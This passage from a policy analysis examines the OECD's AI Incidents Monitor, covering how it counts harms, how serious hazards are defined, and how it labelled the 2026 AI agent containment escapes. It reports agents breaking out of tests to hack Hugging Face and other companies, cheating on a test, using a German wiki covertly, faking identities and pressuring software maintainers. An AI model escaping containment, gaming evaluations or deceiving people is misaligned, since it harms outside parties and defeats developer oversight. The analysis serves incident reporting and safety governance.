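Mengesha and colleagues defend such counts more generally, despite their flaws. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible for harms that rarely reach the news. In their example, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language, but nobody sues, no journalist notices, and the company eventually replaces the model.

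The argument is weaker for dramatic events that the press covers repeatedly. AIM's 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm contained only three individual cases. The count of 77 would be a true minimum only if at least 77 such cases had occurred, which would mean AIM had picked up at most one in 26. AIM may miss that large a share of self-harm cases, which often stay private, but it is unlikely to miss that large a share of deaths in self-driving cars, which regulators investigate and newspapers cover. Someone has to remove the duplicates from the count of those deaths before using it as a minimum.

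A valid lower bound can also be too low to be useful. We can learn almost nothing from three cases of self-harm in a year about how chatbots responded in an estimated 12 million conversations. A rise in the lower bound from one year to the next also does not prove that harm increased, because journalists may have found a larger share of the cases.

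## Whether hazard records can warn of catastrophic harm

A single near miss may show how a catastrophe could happen, even if the database never records another like it. Hazard records could therefore be useful warnings, although AIM's counts are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. The OECD's category of serious AI hazards is broad enough to include such near misses, but AIM does not separate them from its other hazards, and many of its recent hazard entries are about speeches, plans and market fears.

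### What the serious-hazard category covers

A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda add that several smaller hazards can accumulate into a serious one. A model that helped a novice complete most of the steps to make a biological weapon would be a serious hazard, as would a series of small failures in the software that balances a power grid.

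Little evidence suggests that the OECD designed the hazard category with catastrophes in mind. The best evidence that it did is the phrase "precursor events that could lead to harm" in the OECD's 2023 launch post, which could refer to harm of any size. The OECD adapted the definitions from general safety standards and laws. An annex to the 2024 paper lists "catastrophe" as a possible level of severity, but none of the definitions uses the word.

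The threshold for a serious hazard is also low, since one possible death is enough. Even a disaster can be "immediate and localised". By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues explain that an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. A general vocabulary doesn't need such a high threshold, but without one, anyone looking for precursors of catastrophe has to separate them from hazards that threaten one patient or one driver.

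### What AIM records as hazards

AIM gives little help in identifying hazards that could lead to catastrophic harm. The OECD's labelling method has no separate class for serious hazards. A language model generates a severity tag, but the tag doesn't appear on every entry. AIM had a severity filter in 2023, but its search filters no longer included one in September 2026.

The nearest substitute is the filter for type of harm, which includes death. Two of the hazards at the top of the OECD's list in early December were tagged "death". One was a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. The other was Elon Musk's announcement that Tesla aimed to offer self-driving worldwide by 2027.

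The top 20 entries, all from 4 and 5 December, comprised 8 incidents and 12 hazards. None of the hazards was a near miss:

- Five were about the fear that AI will break encryption. Two of these covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, and the others covered precautions by banks, browser makers and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.
- Three were warnings, from Tallinn, Bill Gates and the head of the British intelligence service MI6.
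- Two were about future products, namely Tesla's cars and humanoid robots.
- One was about the Chinese military ties of a company that distributes Nvidia's AI chips.
- One was about security assessments that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models vulnerable to hackers.

The security assessments are the closest to precursors, because they identify a weakness at particular companies. Tallinn's warning describes the gravest harm, but it is about advanced AI in general and doesn't report that anything has gone wrong.

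The list did contain one near miss, which AIM had labelled an incident. Bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. According to AIM's own explanation, the harm "was narrowly averted", so the event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

Two days of entries are a small sample, and a week with a dramatic near miss would have a different mix. Still, speeches by famous people reliably make the news, while a company that catches a dangerous failure in time may never mention it.

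### A clearer test than "could plausibly"

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) praises the OECD's definition of a serious hazard for including near misses and precursors. His main objection is that companies cannot easily tell which events meet it. For example, an AI developer might discover that someone will use its system to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If the developer has no expert on cyberattacks or water systems on call, its staff may not know whether the attack "could plausibly" become a threat to national security.

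Ortega proposes making most of this judgement before release. The developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that uses test results to show that its system does not threaten national security. After release, the developer would have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering the event.

For example, a developer might claim that its system cannot help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise attack critical infrastructure by intercepting communications. If the developer then found the system helping someone carry out such an attack on an electricity substation, the claim would be false and the event would be reportable without anyone having to estimate the probability of a blackout.

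This resembles reporting rules in other dangerous industries, which can require a report when a safeguard fails, even if harm was never close. In 2024, a nuclear operator told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours. Such a facility helps keep radioactive material in if the reactor core melts, but there was no sign that the core would melt. Genetic engineering laboratories must also report an organism that escapes containment, for instance in a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

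Ortega recognises that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible. He suggests that a government agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But this partly brings back the problem he wants to solve, because deciding whether the attack on the water plant weakens such a broad claim is about as hard as deciding whether it could plausibly lead to serious harm. Narrow claims are easier to apply but cover only the dangers the developer has thought of.

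California's SB 53 is more specific. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

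The deception clause covers precursors, but only those that involve deception. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring and hid the fact could qualify before anyone was hurt. A model that reached the internet because an engineer had misconfigured a network would not qualify if it deceived nobody and caused none of the listed harms. Both could be serious hazards under the OECD's definition.

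### How AIM labelled the 2026 escapes

In 2026, AI agents from several developers reached outside systems during tests of their hacking abilities. The causes differed:

- **OpenAI:** models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AIM entry from 21 July.
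- **Anthropic:** models entered the systems of three organisations because of misconfigured test environments, according to another entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).
- **Google:** a model broke into three companies during a test in which its task was to attack a fictional company, as Gibson (2026), in *Google agents attack outside companies*, reports.
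- **UK AI Security Institute (AISI):** this government body had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, as it explains in AISI's *Incident Report*. Willison (2026) quotes its technical report, which found 19 cases of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) also lists cases involving Meta and Moonshot AI, and warns against treating the disclosures as repeats of the same escape. A count of "escapes" would group a model that broke out of its containment with one that had internet access all along.

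AIM correctly labelled the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models an incident. But the reason it gave, disruption of critical infrastructure, is doubtful for a company that hosts AI models. Harm to property fits better, and AIM used that reason a month later in *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (OECD, 2026).

Two other entries classify much the same events as hazards. The summary of the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, yet the explanation for its hazard label is that no direct harm has occurred. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) has the same contradiction. Its summary describes agents hacking outside companies, but its hazard label is based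 on an article about the need for regulation.

AIM made the opposite mistake with AISI's tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this an incident "despite no successful harm", because of the agent's attempts and its pressure on the project's maintainers. Under the definitions, a failed attempt is a hazard, and this one was probably a serious hazard because the code could have spread to everyone who used the software.

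A better argument for calling the event an incident is that the agent reportedly created fake accounts based on real people (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). If this violated those people's rights, the event was an incident even though the attack failed.

The classification of the Anthropic and Google cases depends on whether unauthorised access is itself a harm. An event is an incident if a model exposed personal data or the system's owner had to pay for an investigation, and a hazard if the access had no such consequence.

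Even with correct labels, a search for hazards could miss warnings, because an event that causes minor harm can also show that much worse harm is possible. OpenAI's models stole no customer data from Hugging Face, but a more capable agent that escaped in the same way might do severe damage. The attack was an incident, and the weakness it exposed was a serious hazard. The OECD's reporting framework lets a reporter select both, while AIM gives each event one label. Someone who searched only AIM's hazards would find the attack through mislabelled entries or commentary such as the OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026).

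Neither of the alternative tests clearly covers all of these cases. Ortega's proposal applies only to publicly released systems, though he notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal use. If such a document claimed that the test environment would contain the model, OpenAI's escape would be reportable at once. SB 53's deception clause probably does not cover AISI's most serious case. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "potentially deceptive behaviours", but the agent was deceiving the maintainers of a software project, and the clause is about deceiving the model's developer.

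### What the news missed

AIM cannot record an event until someone tells the press. The delay ranged from about a week to about four months. Even OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's cases became public when the company disclosed them in September.

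| Case | When it happened | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic | Between April and July | 30 July |
| Google | May | 19 September |

Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted an internal review, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). According to EDRM, neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then had detected the activity. A legal duty to report would have revealed these cases sooner only if it had also required someone to check the logs.

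In other cases, a company knew what had happened but did not tell the public. Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that the agents had used a German wiki as a message board. CTech reports that the company commented only after a Reuters story and then acknowledged that its disclosure practices "need to expand". AIM's entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), is dated 6 September, a day after OpenAI confirmed the episode.

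OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which appeared six weeks after the attack. A record of hazards would have been most useful if it had included those signs in June or early July, but a monitor that relies on the news could not have included them before they were reported.

AIM may also be missing far more than these delays suggest. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. AIM's entire database had about 19,660 entries in early December. The comparison is rough, because a company may call something a security incident even if it harmed nobody and never reached an outside system.

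### From near misses to probabilities

Near misses and minor incidents are most useful for learning how safeguards fail. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem, and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Engineers at other companies can use such reports to check whether their test environments have the same weaknesses. An AIM summary can help engineers find these reports, but it is only a few sentences long and cannot replace them.

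Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a near miss is much harder. Nuclear engineers can attempt it because they have detailed models of each plant and long records of how often its parts fail. The NRC's precursor programme estimates how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong.

To see how this might work for AI, suppose that an escaped agent could cause a disaster only by reaching the controls of a power grid and evading everyone who tried to stop it. If 1 in 100 escaped agents reached the controls, and 1 in 10 of those evaded everyone, the conditional probability of disaster after an escape would be:

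0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

If a database estimated how likely each hazard was to lead to disaster, it could rank an AI system's escape with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster far above a harmless product announcement. That probability is made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real one.

Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discuss this difficulty in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post from 4 December 2026 that gives their own views. They begin with the agent escapes and link to an AIM entry about them. They argue that policymakers often cannot estimate the probability or severity of AI harms with confidence, because there is little historical evidence and models are changing fast. Models' behaviour in tests also doesn't always predict what they will do after release. They recommend making society more resilient instead of relying only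 on predictions, for example by reducing vulnerabilities and limiting how far harm can spread.

A short record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If 20 agents had escaped without causing a disaster, the chance of disaster per escape could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 20,000 escapes without a disaster, the upper limit would be about 0.015%. Companies could therefore make the public record much more informative by publishing the number of times their agents had escaped, including escapes that caused no harm.

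The calculation assumes that every escape is equally dangerous, which is unlikely to be true if later agents are better at hacking. It also applies only to the kind of event in the record, so even 20,000 harmless escapes would provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
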